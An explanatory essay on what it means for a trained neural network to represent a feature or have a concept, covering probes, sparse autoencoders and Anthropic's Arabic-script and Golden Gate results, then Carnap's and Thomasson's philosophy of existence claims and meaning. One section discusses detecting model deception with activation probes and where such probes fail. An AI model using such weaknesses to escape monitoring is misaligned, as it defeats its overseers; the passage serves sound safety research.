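# When a trained neural network can be said to have a concept or represent a feature

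## What is being asked when a network is said to have a concept

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and compute how likely each possible continuation is. People who study the insides of such networks often describe their findings in words normally used for minds and meanings. They say that a network "has a feature for Arabic text", "represents the board" in a game, or has a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of these reports come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. The measurements behind a report are usually easy to state, but it is harder to say what they must show for the report to be true, and researchers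 and philosophers disagree about it.

### How a network gets its weights

Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron raises or lowers the other's activity. Each neuron also has a bias, a number that shifts the level at which it becomes active. The weights start out random. Training feeds text through the network and compares the probabilities it computes for the next token (a word or a fragment of one) with the token that actually came next. The loss is a single number that measures the error. An algorithm calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. Repeating this procedure over billions of tokens produces a network that predicts text well.

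Nobody enters a rule of grammar, a list of Arabic letters or a definition of a bridge into a neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says: "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The distinctions a network learns depend on which ones reduce the loss. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge and the Brooklyn Bridge. If telling them apart helps to predict the words after "a famous bridge in America", training will tend to produce weights that do so. The network will not learn the difference if it never helps with any prediction. Because no line of code puts a concept into the network, evidence about whether it has one has to come from measuring the trained network.

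### Activations and directions

When an input passes through the network, each neuron produces a number called its activation. The activations of a layer with *n* neurons form a list of *n* numbers, which specifies a point in *n*-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed list of *n* numbers whose squares add up to 1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives how far the layer's activations extend along that direction.

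Take an invented layer of three neurons and the direction (0.6, −0.8, 0). An Arabic sentence produces the activations (5, 1, 2), so its reading along the direction is 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.2. Two other sentences give lower readings:

| Input | Activations | Reading along (0.6, −0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic sentence | (5, 1, 2) | 2.2 |
| English sentence | (5, 4, 2) | −0.2 |
| Russian sentence | (1, 1, 2) | −0.2 |

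The first neuron is equally active for English and Arabic, the second is equally active for Russian and Arabic, and the third's activity never changes. The direction therefore distinguishes the Arabic sentence from the other two, although no single neuron does.

Real networks give researchers the same reason to look past single neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An earlier Anthropic study, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), proposes an explanation. A layer of *n* neurons can have only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore represent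 more properties than it has neurons if it gives each property its own direction and tolerates some interference, meaning that activity along one direction registers faintly along others. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and they produced it in very small networks that had to represent five properties in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important properties when all five were usually present, but it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent nine times in ten. The interference then did little harm because the properties seldom occurred together.

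### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

Researchers use three main tools to connect directions with properties. One is the probe, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. To build a probe for Arabic, a researcher collects activations for texts labelled "Arabic" or "not Arabic" and fits the probe to the labels. The simplest probes consist of a direction and a threshold. If the probe predicts well on new texts, the activations carry information about whether a text is Arabic, though the network may not use that information.

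To test whether a network uses a feature, a researcher can change an activation partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with the normal one. Setting the activation's component along a direction to zero removes that direction's contribution, and raising it exaggerates the contribution. Beckmann and Queloz describe a well-known case in which researchers found a unit inside Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked about its physical form, the model ordinarily answers that it has none. When the researchers held the unit at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and suspension cables.

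Probes have the limitation that someone must choose the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder avoids this. It is a second network, trained on recorded activations of the first, and it rewrites each activation **x** as an approximate sum

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

where **b** is a fixed offset, the **d**'s are directions from a large learned list, and each *f* is a coefficient for how much of that direction the activation contains. Its training penalises two things: any difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one, and the total size of the coefficients. The penalty on size pushes most coefficients to zero, so that only a few directions describe any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations, and in the run they studied most closely they obtained a list of 4,096 directions.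 Only then did people read the texts that made a coefficient large and give the direction a name. Researchers dispute whether such a list reveals the network's own parts, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that other lists can describe the same activity.

### Vehicle and content

The names people give to directions are ambiguous. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that represents something, from its content, the thing or property that the state represents. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content. In the Golden Gate case, the vehicle is a pattern of numbers inside Claude 3 Sonnet, and the content, if it has one, is the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticizes interpretability researchers for using "feature"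 to mean both.

Recent papers use "feature" in both senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space, which makes them vehicles. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, which makes it a content. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples of single papers that use the word both ways. Some of the variation reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which lists neurons, directions and components of larger circuits among the things researchers call features. It is clearer to use "feature" for the property and to call the internal part a neuron or a direction. Then one can ask separately which properties a network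 represents and which of its parts represent them, since these questions need different experiments.

Keeping vehicle and content apart still leaves open which properties count as features. *Toy Models of Superposition* considered three working definitions in 2022:

- A feature is any function of the input. This lets in far too much, because an arbitrary mixture such as "cat plus car" would qualify as readily as "cat".
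- A feature is a property that humans can understand. This leaves out too much, since a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised.
- A feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Elhage and colleagues worked with this definition while admitting that it is "slightly circular": it explains what a network represents by what a larger network would use a neuron to represent.

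They declined to commit to any of the three, and later authors have tried other approaches. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for the vehicle, and require that its activity both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect behaviour associated with it. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not humans have a word for it. This standard is modest, since many philosophers would say that having a concept also involves drawing the right conclusions from it and being able to misapply it.

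### Two questions about one claim

The disagreement over definitions mixes two questions. The first is whether our words "feature" and "represents" correctly apply to a given network. We answer it by looking at how competent speakers use those words and then at the facts about the network. Some philosophers hold that every question about what exists comes down to rules of use and ordinary facts in this way. The second question is whether the network's own processing uses an internal state according to the rules that define a concept. If it does, the state should become active when the concept applies, and its effects on later computation should match the consequences that the concept has.

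A system can register a condition without having the concept of it. A thermometer, for example, registers a fever, but nothing in it connects the height of the mercury with illness.

Bricken and colleagues made a version of the claim "this model has an Arabic-text feature" about a one-layer language model, based on a direction found by their sparse autoencoder and labelled A/1/3450. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the direction is active. That share is 25% when the direction is only faintly active and 98% when its activity is above 5. Removing the direction's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. The researchers also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and held the direction at its highest observed value. The resulting change in the output was consistent with their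 interpretation of the direction as representing Arabic script.

By the field's usual standards, this is good evidence that the model has a feature for Arabic script. The direction's activity predicts Arabic script and affects the output in a fitting way, which is what Barez and colleagues ask for. But the direction is also active on Farsi and Urdu, which are different languages written in Arabic script. The concept of Arabic, the language, excludes Farsi and includes Arabic typed in Latin letters, so the model does not use this direction as that concept requires. Its use is closer to the concept of Arabic script, but the evidence covers only part of what that concept involves. Someone who has the concept can also infer that the text runs from right to left, or that a reader of Hebrew may not be able to read it. The experiments show that the direction makes further Arabic-script tokens more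 likely, but they do not test for any such inference. One can therefore accept that the model has a feature for Arabic script, deny that this direction gives it the concept of Arabic, and leave open whether it has the concept of Arabic script.

A network could also have a concept without having a single feature for it. In some samples A/1/3450 is inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different direction becomes active in exactly those places. A third direction responds to the first half of characters that the model receives in two pieces. A much stronger network could conceivably use hundreds of such partial states to handle Arabic faultlessly and draw all the right conclusions from a text's being Arabic. A search for "the Arabic feature" in that network might fail, but the network would still have a good claim to the concept.

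### Why the answer matters: the case of deception

The same two questions matter more for deception than for a small model's concept of Arabic, because developers may act on the answer. Many safety researchers hope to find signs of deception in a model's activations before the model does any damage. Suppose a probe separates honest from deceptive answers in a test set, and its makers say the model has a deception feature. They may be right, as the field uses the word "feature". But Williams and colleagues give the standard philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing someone else to form a false belief. Jokes, fiction, role play and plain error all produce false statements without deception, and a speaker can deceive without saying anything false by leaving something out. If the probe's direction tracks false statements, the probe would flag fiction and miss misleading omissions.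 Barez and colleagues hold that when a probe flags deceptive reasoning, researchers still need interventions to find out whether it is a false alarm.

Williams and colleagues describe a case in which this distinction changed how researchers work. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell found that probes could decode from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann replied that the probes generalised poorly, and that a state that carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce suitable behaviour. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the poor generalisation, and intervened on the states to test whether they affected the model's output.

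Claims that a model lacks a concept are also ambiguous. "This model has no concept of deception" may mean that nobody has found a single direction for it, which is compatible with a concept spread over many states. It may instead mean that the model lacks the intentions and beliefs that deception requires, and whether even the most advanced models have these is controversial. Neither reading would show that the model is harmless, because a model with no concept of deception could still persistently give answers that users predictably misread. Some researchers use a weaker notion of deception that covers such behavior, whatever happens inside the model.

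## Settling questions of existence by rules of use

"Does this network have a feature for Arabic script?" looks like a question about what exists. Rudolf Carnap developed the modern version of the idea that rules of use and ordinary facts can settle such questions. He was a logician in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted to rid philosophy of questions that no evidence could answer.

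### Carnap's linguistic frameworks

Empiricists hold that knowledge of the world comes from experience, but physics and mathematics refer to numbers, properties and other things that nobody can see or touch. Many empiricists were uneasy about using such language. Carnap (1950) argued in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* that using it does not commit anyone to a doctrine about an invisible realm.

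A speaker who wants to talk about a new kind of thing needs new expressions and rules for using them. Carnap calls such a system a linguistic framework. The framework for natural numbers contains numerals such as "five", the general term "number", words for properties and relations such as "odd" and "greater than", and variables. The variables allow sentences like "there is an *n* such that *n* is prime". He regards the general term and the variables as the essential additions, since people could say "I have ten fingers" before they spoke of numbers as things.

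People can then ask about existence in two ways. An internal question uses the framework's own expressions, and the framework's rules determine what counts as an answer. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" requires a proof. "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" belongs to the framework of everyday things and requires looking at the desk. Even "Are there numbers?" has an internal answer, which follows trivially from the fact that five is a number.

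An external question is about whether the whole system is real. Carnap thinks it has no true or false answer, because being real in the scientific sense means being an element of the system, and the system is not an element of itself. He could not think of any evidence that a believer in numbers and a disbeliever would both accept as relevant. People still face a practical choice about whether to adopt the language, which they can base on how efficient, fruitful and simple it is for their purposes. These qualities are matters of degree. The success of talk about things makes it advisable to keep talking that way, but does not confirm that "the thing world" is real.

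An internal claim, such as the claim that there are electrons, still needs empirical evidence. If Carnap's distinction were applied to networks, "Does this model have a feature for Arabic script?" would be an empirical question that researchers can get wrong, while "Are there really such things as features?" would be a question about whether the vocabulary is useful.

W. V. Quine, Carnap's best-known critic, saw no sharp line between accepting a language and accepting a claim made in it, as Carnap acknowledges in a note. If Quine is right, researchers who adopt the vocabulary of features have already accepted, to some degree, a claim about how networks work.

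### Thomasson's easy arguments

Amie Thomasson, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, has developed Carnap's treatment of internal questions into a method that she calls easy ontology, ontology being the study of what exists. Her fullest statement of it is the book *Ontology Made Easy* (2015). The method rests on application conditions, the rules of use that help to give a noun its meaning and that fix when it succeeds in referring to something. Her principle, which Button (2016), in *Deflationary metaphysics and ordinary language*, quotes and criticizes, amounts to this:

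> Things of kind K exist if and only if the world meets the application conditions that speakers actually associate with "K".

The application conditions for "corporation", for example, involve paperwork and fees. Someone who understands the word and finds that the founders have filed the papers and paid the fees has established that the corporation exists. There is no further question about whether it *really* exists. Thomasson adds that the condition for applying "K" must not simply be that Ks exist, because then nobody could check the condition without already knowing whether Ks exist. Brenner makes this restriction central to his criticism in *Easy Ontology, Application Conditions and Infinite Regress*.

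Nouns for things we count also have co-application conditions, which determine when two uses of the noun refer to the same thing. For example, they settle whether a company that changes its name is still the same corporation.

An easy argument starts from a truth that nobody contests and reaches an existence claim by steps that competent speakers find trivial. One of Button's examples of her method runs:

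1. That rug is red.
2. So that rug has the property of being red.
3. So there are properties.

Philosophers have long disputed whether properties exist. Thomasson holds that anyone who understands the word "property" can infer from "The house is red" that the house has the property of redness, and so that properties exist. In *Should Ontology Be Explanatory?* (Thomasson, 2024), she points to how people react when someone rejects the first step. Listeners may doubt a speaker who says that a house is red but has no door, but they will be puzzled by one who says that it is red but lacks the property of redness. People also say "The house is in a snowy region, so it probably has a pitched roof", but "The house is red, so it probably has the property of redness" sounds wrong. "Probably" fits an inference from evidence, so Thomasson takes the oddity as a sign that this inference is of another kind.

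She had earlier given a more general derivation. Thomasson (2014), in *Deflationism in Semantics and Metaphysics*, starts from the view that calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it: "Five is odd" is true if and only if five is odd. Given the truth of that sentence, ordinary logic supplies the rest:

1. Five is odd.
2. So there is an *x* such that *x* = 5 and *x* is odd.
3. So there is an *x* such that *x* = 5, which means that five exists.
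4. Also from line 2, there is an *x* such that *x* is odd, which means that odd things exist.

The same steps lead from "The table is brown" to the existence of tables. If existence claims follow from true sentences, and nothing substantial that true sentences share makes them all true, then no single test of existence can cover every case. Thomasson therefore rejects the demand that anything real must have causal powers, be independent of minds, or appear in our best scientific theory. Things of a particular kind may still have to meet demanding conditions to exist. In *Changing Metaphysics*, Thomasson (2018) describes metaphysics as needing only empirical information and work on concepts, which includes deciding which concepts we ought to use.

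### What a vocabulary is for

Before asking whether something exists, pragmatist philosophers ask what people use the relevant vocabulary to do. Huw Price is a leading defender of this approach. On Thomasson's account of his view, some terms function to vary with something in the environment, while others represent only in the sense that they play a certain part in inference. Thomasson would further separate terms that track things people observe, such as "wolf" and "river", from terms introduced to name unobserved things that would explain observations, such as "electron" and "black hole". She suspects that many of the nouns philosophers argue about serve neither function.

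This bears on a test, common since Quine, under which we should accept that a kind of thing exists only if it adds explanatory power to our theories. The test works well for mice. Holes in the food packets, droppings on the floor and scuffling at night are good evidence of mice because mice would cause all three. The test works badly for properties. Saying that a barn is red because it has the property of redness only restates the fact, as Molière's doctor does when he says that poppies make people sleepy because they have a "dormitive virtue". Quine rejected properties for this reason. Thomasson agrees that properties do not explain such facts, but she rejects his conclusion because speakers do not use "property" to name a cause.

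Thomasson's account of why speakers use such nouns draws on the linguist Michael Halliday. Turning a verb or an adjective into a noun lets speakers count, compare and classify. For example, they can say that "the cleaning of the car" took all afternoon. Doctors who can talk about properties can ask which property all their cardiac patients share. The noun helps them ask for an explanation, and perhaps state one, even though it doesn't name what does the explaining. Following a proposal by the philosopher Katherine Hawley, Thomasson says that an entity "fuels" an explanation only if the theory could not give that explanation without it. Moral vocabulary may not serve to explain anything, since people use it to guide and justify conduct, so she objects to judging every vocabulary by its explanatory power.

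The argument refutes explanatory power as a general test of existence, but not as a test for nouns used to explain things, such as "microbe". Interpretability researchers use "feature" at least partly to explain what networks do, so they may not be able to ignore the test.

### An easy argument about a network

Thomasson's pattern carries over to networks. The following illustration uses A/1/3450, the direction that Bricken and colleagues connected with Arabic script in a small language model:

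1. Activity along this direction rises with Arabic script, and changing that activity changes the output in a fitting way.
2. A network has a feature for a property if activity along some direction rises with the property and changes the output in a fitting way.
3. So this network has a feature for Arabic script.
4. So there are features: properties that parts of networks stand for.

Line 1 reports measurements, and line 2 states the conditions under which "has a feature for" applies. For someone who accepts both, they settle whether the feature is really there. Anyone who still doubted it would have to dispute a measurement or propose different conditions.

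Proposing different conditions is easy. With the rug, practically every English speaker accepts the step from "is red" to "has the property of being red". Line 2 of the network argument is only one of several definitions in use, and the verdict changes with the definition:

| Condition for having a feature for Arabic script | Does the model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Arabic script is some function of the input | Yes, before anyone measures anything |
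| Activity along a direction predicts Arabic script | Yes |
| The activity also affects the output in a fitting way | Yes |
| A sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to Arabic script | Unknown without evidence about larger networks |
| A direction is active on all Arabic script and on nothing else | Not on the evidence of A/1/3450: 19% of the tokens on which it is active are something else |

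People who give different answers here can agree about every number that Bricken and colleagues reported. They differ over what to call a feature, and Carnap thought we should judge that kind of choice by its usefulness. A loose condition may be enough for roughly cataloguing a network's contents, but a developer who intends to shut a model down whenever its "deception feature" becomes active needs a much stricter one.

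Using "feature" for the direction itself would not avoid the choice, because any layer with more than one neuron has infinitely many directions, whether or not the network uses them. The evidence is needed to show that a given direction *counts* as a feature.

The argument also settles only whether our word applies. A doctor who says that a patient has a fever follows a rule about body temperature that the patient need not know. Line 2 is likewise a rule for researchers. It does not require the network to follow any rule, even tacitly, so the conclusion leaves open whether the network uses the direction in the way the concept of Arabic script requires. Carnap came closer to that issue when he later asked what an investigator could learn about a robot's meanings from how it was built.

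One could also construct an easy argument for "This network has the concept of Arabic script." Its second line would have to state what having a concept requires. If that includes drawing the right inferences, researchers would know which facts to look for, but they would still have to find out how the network itself uses its states before they could assert the first line.

### Nouns that name nothing

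Some arguments of the same form plainly fail. In Button's example, rain stopped the cricket match, so rain put the kibosh on the cricket match, so there are kiboshes. The first inference is fine in colloquial English, but the inference to the existence of kiboshes is absurd. A defender of easy ontology has to explain how this argument differs from the one about the rug.

Thomasson's explanation, in her 2015 book, is that "kibosh" has application conditions but no co-application conditions. Speakers know when something has put the kibosh on something else, but not when two kiboshes would be the same. Button thinks "kibosh" lacks application conditions too, because English gives a meaning only to the whole phrase "put the kibosh on". Nobody can point to a kibosh or compare one with another, so English does not yet have a noun "kibosh" that could have application conditions.

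Button proposes looking at how people use a word across a whole practice. Numbers do well by this standard, as do colours. People say, for example, that the number of bagels is the same as the number of brunch guests, or that four is one of the even numbers. "The property of sliminess" does poorly, because people point to slimy things but hardly ever identify or compare the sliminess itself. He concludes that the argument for properties is far from trivial. He grants that this does not contradict Thomasson's official position, since she calls a question "easy" if answering it takes no distinctively metaphysical work, though it may take a good deal of work on language.

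"Feature" does better than "kibosh" on this test. Researchers label particular directions, plot their activity and compare the properties they seem to stand for. Counting features is harder. When A/1/3450 is inactive on the prefix "al-" and another direction becomes active there, the network might have one feature carried by two directions, or two features. Counting the entries in a sparse autoencoder's list does not help, because researchers choose the list's length before training. "This network has a feature for Arabic script" therefore makes reasonably clear sense, but without agreed co-application conditions, "This network has 4,096 features" does not.

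Shalkowski and Daly (2025), in *The Prolix and the Pleonastic*, extend the complaint to the argument for properties itself. "Ned has the luck of the devil" means that Ned is very lucky, and nobody infers from it that there is a devil. They suggest that "The table has the property of brownness" is also an idiom, a wordy way of saying that the table is brown. The easy argument needs a single reading of this sentence that both follows from "The table is brown" and implies that there is such a thing as brownness. The idiomatic reading follows but does not imply this, while the literal reading implies it but does not follow.

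Thomasson has long held that paraphrases of this kind achieve nothing. If the two sentences are equivalent, she argues, the shorter one already commits the speaker to the property, and rewording only hides the commitment. Shalkowski and Daly answer that the same reasoning would commit anyone who calls Ned lucky to the luck of the devil. They also ask what "has the property of being F" does for speakers that "is F" does not. One answer can be drawn from the doctors' question in Thomasson's 2024 paper, though she did not write it as a reply to them. A doctor who asks which property the patients share does not yet know which adjective to use, so "is F" cannot replace the noun. That weakens the comparison with "the luck of the devil", but it does not settle the dispute, because Shalkowski and Daly allow a reading of "there is some property" that does not assert an additional entity.

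This dispute matters less for networks. A researcher who sides with Shalkowski and Daly can treat "The model has a feature for Arabic script" as shorthand for the measurements in line 1, and still make the same predictions and run the same experiments.

### Whether speakers share the rules

A deeper objection is that there may be no rules of the kind Thomasson needs. Shalkowski and Daly compare two arguments for the existence of a table. Thomasson's begins with particles arranged in the shape of a table and uses the rules for "table" to conclude that there is one. Theirs begins with experiences as of a table, and dispositions to have more of them, and uses the same rules to reach the same conclusion. If the second argument were sound, it would support phenomenalism, the view that physical objects consist in actual and possible experiences. Shalkowski and Daly expect easy ontologists to reject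 it, but they see nothing in the rules for "table" that would permit only the first argument. They think both premises give people good *reason to say* that there is a table, but that neither states what it is for there to be one.

Line 2 of the network argument can be read in the same two ways. Some researchers may hold that prediction and a fitting effect are all there is to having a feature, while others may treat them as evidence of something further, such as the network's relying on the distinction in question across many tasks. The second group can accept the measurements and still deny that the network has the feature, because they take line 2 to be a fallible inference.

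Shalkowski and Daly also find the supposed rules obscure, since nobody has stated one completely and speakers are not aware of following them. Thomasson had already replied, in a 2014 article that they discuss, that speakers are also unaware of most rules of grammar but are still answerable to them. Shalkowski and Daly accept that speakers need not be aware of the rules, but they reject the comparison with grammar. Linguists have stated grammatical rules, which is possible because competent speakers largely agree about which sentences are grammatical. Competent speakers do not agree that "The table is brown" implies the existence of a property. This is a fair point against Thomasson's reply, at least when the speakers include philosophers.

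Button argues that even speakers who fully understand a word may have conflicting commitments. He imagines a room containing only two tables of 30 kg each. Thomasson accepts that any collection of particles, however scattered, makes up an object, because we could always introduce a noun for it. Some of the parts of the two tables must then make up an object of exactly 51 kg, but most people would deny that the room contains one. Button invents a philosopher, Nihal, who agrees with most people about this but also agrees with Thomasson that either tables and scattered objects both exist or neither does. Nihal therefore concludes that there are no tables, only particles arranged like tables.

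Thomasson can reply that the claim about 51 kg is true on a very broad use of "thing", and that people reject it because they have a narrower use in mind. But Nihal can reinterpret everyday talk of tables just as freely. Button concludes that ordinary usage favours neither of them.

Talk of features can produce the same sort of conflict. Suppose a network has one direction for cats and another for cars. Activity along the direction halfway between them rises with both cats and cars, and increasing it makes words about both more likely. A researcher might believe three things: that a direction represents a feature if its activity predicts that feature and changing the activity has a fitting effect; that if this test is enough, the network has a feature for "cat or car"; and that the network has no such feature. These beliefs are inconsistent, and a survey of how researchers talk would not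 show which one to give up.

People who use a technical term can stipulate its definition, which they can't do with everyday words. "The average family", for example, is defined in terms of ratios, so nobody thinks that the average family, with its 2.1 children, is a family. Researchers could define "feature" just as strictly, which would answer the complaint that the rule for using it is obscure. But readers who define the word differently would have no reason to accept the conclusion in their own sense of it.

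### Where application conditions come to an end

Brenner's objection concerns the restriction that the condition for applying "K" must not be that Ks exist. The conditions for applying "corporation" must therefore mention other things, such as paperwork. "Paperwork" also has application conditions, which mention further things, and so on. If the series never ends, no finite speaker could learn or check it. If it eventually returns to corporations, nobody can find out whether corporations exist without already knowing.

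Brenner uses two made-up nouns from Thomasson's own discussion, "xheart" and "xliver", to show what goes wrong in the circular case. The rule for "xheart" is that an xheart exists whenever a heart exists and no xlivers do. The rule for "xliver" is that an xliver exists whenever a liver exists and no xhearts do. Someone who knows all about hearts and livers still cannot work out from these rules whether there are any xhearts.

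Thomasson's 2015 book makes two suggestions that might stop the series. The first is to state some conditions without mentioning any objects, in sentences like "It is cupping around here", modeled on "It is raining". Brenner replies that this sentence means either that there is a cup, which her restriction forbids, or something about particles or other stuff, in which case the series continues. The second is that our most basic concept of an object has perceptual conditions, and infants apply it when they perceive something cohesive and bounded that persists through space and time. Brenner objects that perception can mislead, so no perceptual input guarantees that there is an object. He would drop the restriction, but Thomasson needs it to settle disputed existence questions by checking undisputed facts.

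The endless series is no more of a problem for "feature" than for "table", and in practice researchers stop at numbers they can read from a computer. Circularity is the more serious risk. Bereska and Gavves's definition of features, for example, relies on representation. If a part of a network "represents" Arabic script only in the sense that the network has a feature for it, a researcher using their definition is no better placed than someone looking for xhearts. To avoid the circle, one has to say, without using the word "feature", what it takes for an internal state to represent a property.

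## Carnap's robot and reading meanings from a machine's construction

A definition of "feature" establishes how researchers use that word, but they have to study a system to find out how it uses its own words or internal states. Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, proposed a method for doing this with human speakers and argued that it would work even better on a robot if the investigator had its blueprint.

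The method concerns the difference between a word's extension, the class of things it applies to, and its intension, the general condition a thing must meet for the word to apply. The extension of the German word "blau" is the class of all blue things, and its intension is the property of being blue. Quine and some other philosophers accepted that linguists can discover extensions by ordinary scientific means, but they found talk of intensions obscure. Carnap wanted to show that intensions are just as open to investigation.

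### "Horse" or "horse or unicorn"

Carnap imagines a linguist who knows no German studying the speech of one man, Karl. The linguist sorts the things in some region into those Karl is willing to call "Hund" (dog), those he refuses to, and those he won't classify either way. A large third class shows that the word is vague. As in any empirical science, the linguist can go wrong, because Karl may misunderstand a question or mistake what he sees, and because the linguist must generalise the results to animals Karl has not seen.

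Suppose two linguists agree about every actual thing to which Karl would apply the word "Pferd", but one defines it in his dictionary as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, both entries give the word the same extension, and the linguists can't use anything Karl says about actual animals to decide between them.

Carnap's solution is to ask about possible cases. The linguist describes an animal like a horse but with a single horn on its forehead, or shows Karl a picture of one, and asks whether he would call it a "Pferd". A yes supports "horse or unicorn", and a no supports "horse". Karl can answer without believing in unicorns, since people discuss plans, dreams and fairy tales without difficulty. The linguist may even ask about things the laws of nature rule out.

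Later work in logic made the idea mathematical by treating an intension as a function that takes a possible state of the world and returns an extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, quotes the philosopher David Lewis as crediting him with this plan. The two dictionary entries correspond to different functions, although they agree about the actual world:

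| Proposed meaning of "Pferd" | Extension in the actual world | Extension in a world that also contains one unicorn |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | All the horses | All the horses |
| Horse or unicorn | All the horses | All the horses and the unicorn |

"Einhorn" (unicorn) and "Kobold" (goblin) both apply to nothing, so they have the same extension. If extension were all that a dictionary could get right, a dictionary that translated "Einhorn" as "goblin" and "Kobold" as "unicorn" would be as accurate as the usual ones. Carnap doubts that any linguist would accept such a dictionary.

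Asking about possible cases can also reveal vagueness that doesn't show up in actual ones. Karl can easily decide which living animals to call "Mensch" (human being), but he may have no answer about a creature halfway between a man and a dog, or a man and a hawk. Carnap concludes that Karl does not completely understand his own word, though this seldom matters in practice.

### Meaning as a disposition

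What the linguist discovers by these questions is a disposition, a standing tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Leaving vagueness aside, Carnap's definition comes to this:

> A predicate "Q" has the property F as its intension for a speaker X if X is disposed to apply "Q" to an object when, and only when, the object has F.

To allow for vagueness, Carnap replaces F with a pair of properties, F₁ and F₂. X is disposed to affirm "Q" of an object if and only if it has F₁, and to deny "Q" of it if and only if it has F₂. Objects with neither property make up the zone of vagueness. If Karl would call every ordinary horse a "Pferd", would deny the word of cows and dogs, and would not know what to say about unicorns, then unicorns have neither his F₁ nor his F₂. The definition covers only properties that the speaker can observe or that can be defined in terms of observable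 ones. Two expressions are synonymous for a speaker at a given time if they have the same intension for that speaker at that time.

Carnap describes two ways to find out whether something has a disposition. In the behaviouristic method, the investigator produces the relevant condition and observes the response. In "structure analysis", the investigator studies the thing's internal state in enough detail to calculate the response from general laws. For example, to find out whether a car can reach a certain acceleration on a level road at 10 miles per hour, an investigator can drive it, or examine the engine and calculate the answer from the laws of physics. Structure analysis of Karl would require a detailed description of his nervous system, which was far out of reach in 1955, so Carnap turned to a robot whose internal structure an investigator could know.

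### Calculating a robot's answers

Carnap's robot has its own language, three input organs and one output organ. Input A is a visual organ for objects placed in front of it. Input B takes a description of a kind of object, written in the robot's language or punched as holes in a card. Input C takes a predicate. The investigator uses C with either A or B, never both, to ask whether the predicate applies to the object at A or to anything that fits the description at B. The robot can affirm, deny or abstain. It might abstain, for instance, because the description leaves the matter open.

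An investigator could question the robot as the linguist questioned Karl, but one who has the blueprint can calculate its answers instead. The first of the calculation's two stages concerns input A. Suppose it follows from the blueprint and the laws of physics that when "Q" is at C, the robot affirms if and only if the object at A has F₁, and denies if and only if it has F₂. Then the boundary of the word's intension lies between F₁ and F₂. For colour words, an investigator with enough colour samples might make the gap between them very small.

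The first stage gives the investigator a small vocabulary of interpreted words, which the second stage uses in descriptions at input B. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first stage has identified the robot's words for "red", "round" and "small". The investigator then finds from the blueprint how the robot would respond to the predicate "P" at C. It would affirm exactly when the description implies that the object is red and round, deny exactly when the description implies that the object is not both, and otherwise abstain, as it would if the card had only the word for "small". The investigator can conclude that "P" means "red and round" and use it to interpret further words.

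Carnap claims that structure analysis, where it is possible, is more powerful than the behaviouristic method. An investigator using the behaviouristic method asks questions, learns one answer at a time and must generalise from them. A derivation from the robot's blueprint can cover every case at once, and under favourable conditions it gives the complete intension. The investigator can also calculate what the robot would answer in cases that nobody can stage, such as a unicorn placed in front of input A.

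The calculation fails when the assumption about the object in front of the robot contradicts a law that the calculation needs. For example, the investigator may need the law that any iron body at 60 °F (about 16 °C) is solid to show that the robot's iron cogwheels will not melt. If the investigator also assumes that a piece of *liquid* iron at 60 °F is in front of input A, the premises contradict each other. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the premises would imply both that the robot affirms and that it does not.

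Carnap avoids the problem by using input B, which takes descriptions on punched cards. The investigator assumes only that a card with the description "liquid iron body with the temperature of 60 °F" is in the machine, which is physically possible. The robot treats the description as a premise and deduces what it can. Its premises don't include the law about iron, so it doesn't reach a contradiction. If it deduces that a predicate "R" applies, then the intension of "R" includes this physically impossible kind of thing.

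### A trained network in the robot's place

The weights of a trained network and the program that runs them are together a complete blueprint of it. Anyone who has both can calculate the network's output for any input, including a string of characters that nobody has ever written. The calculation uses the same arithmetic whether the text describes a horse, a unicorn or liquid iron.

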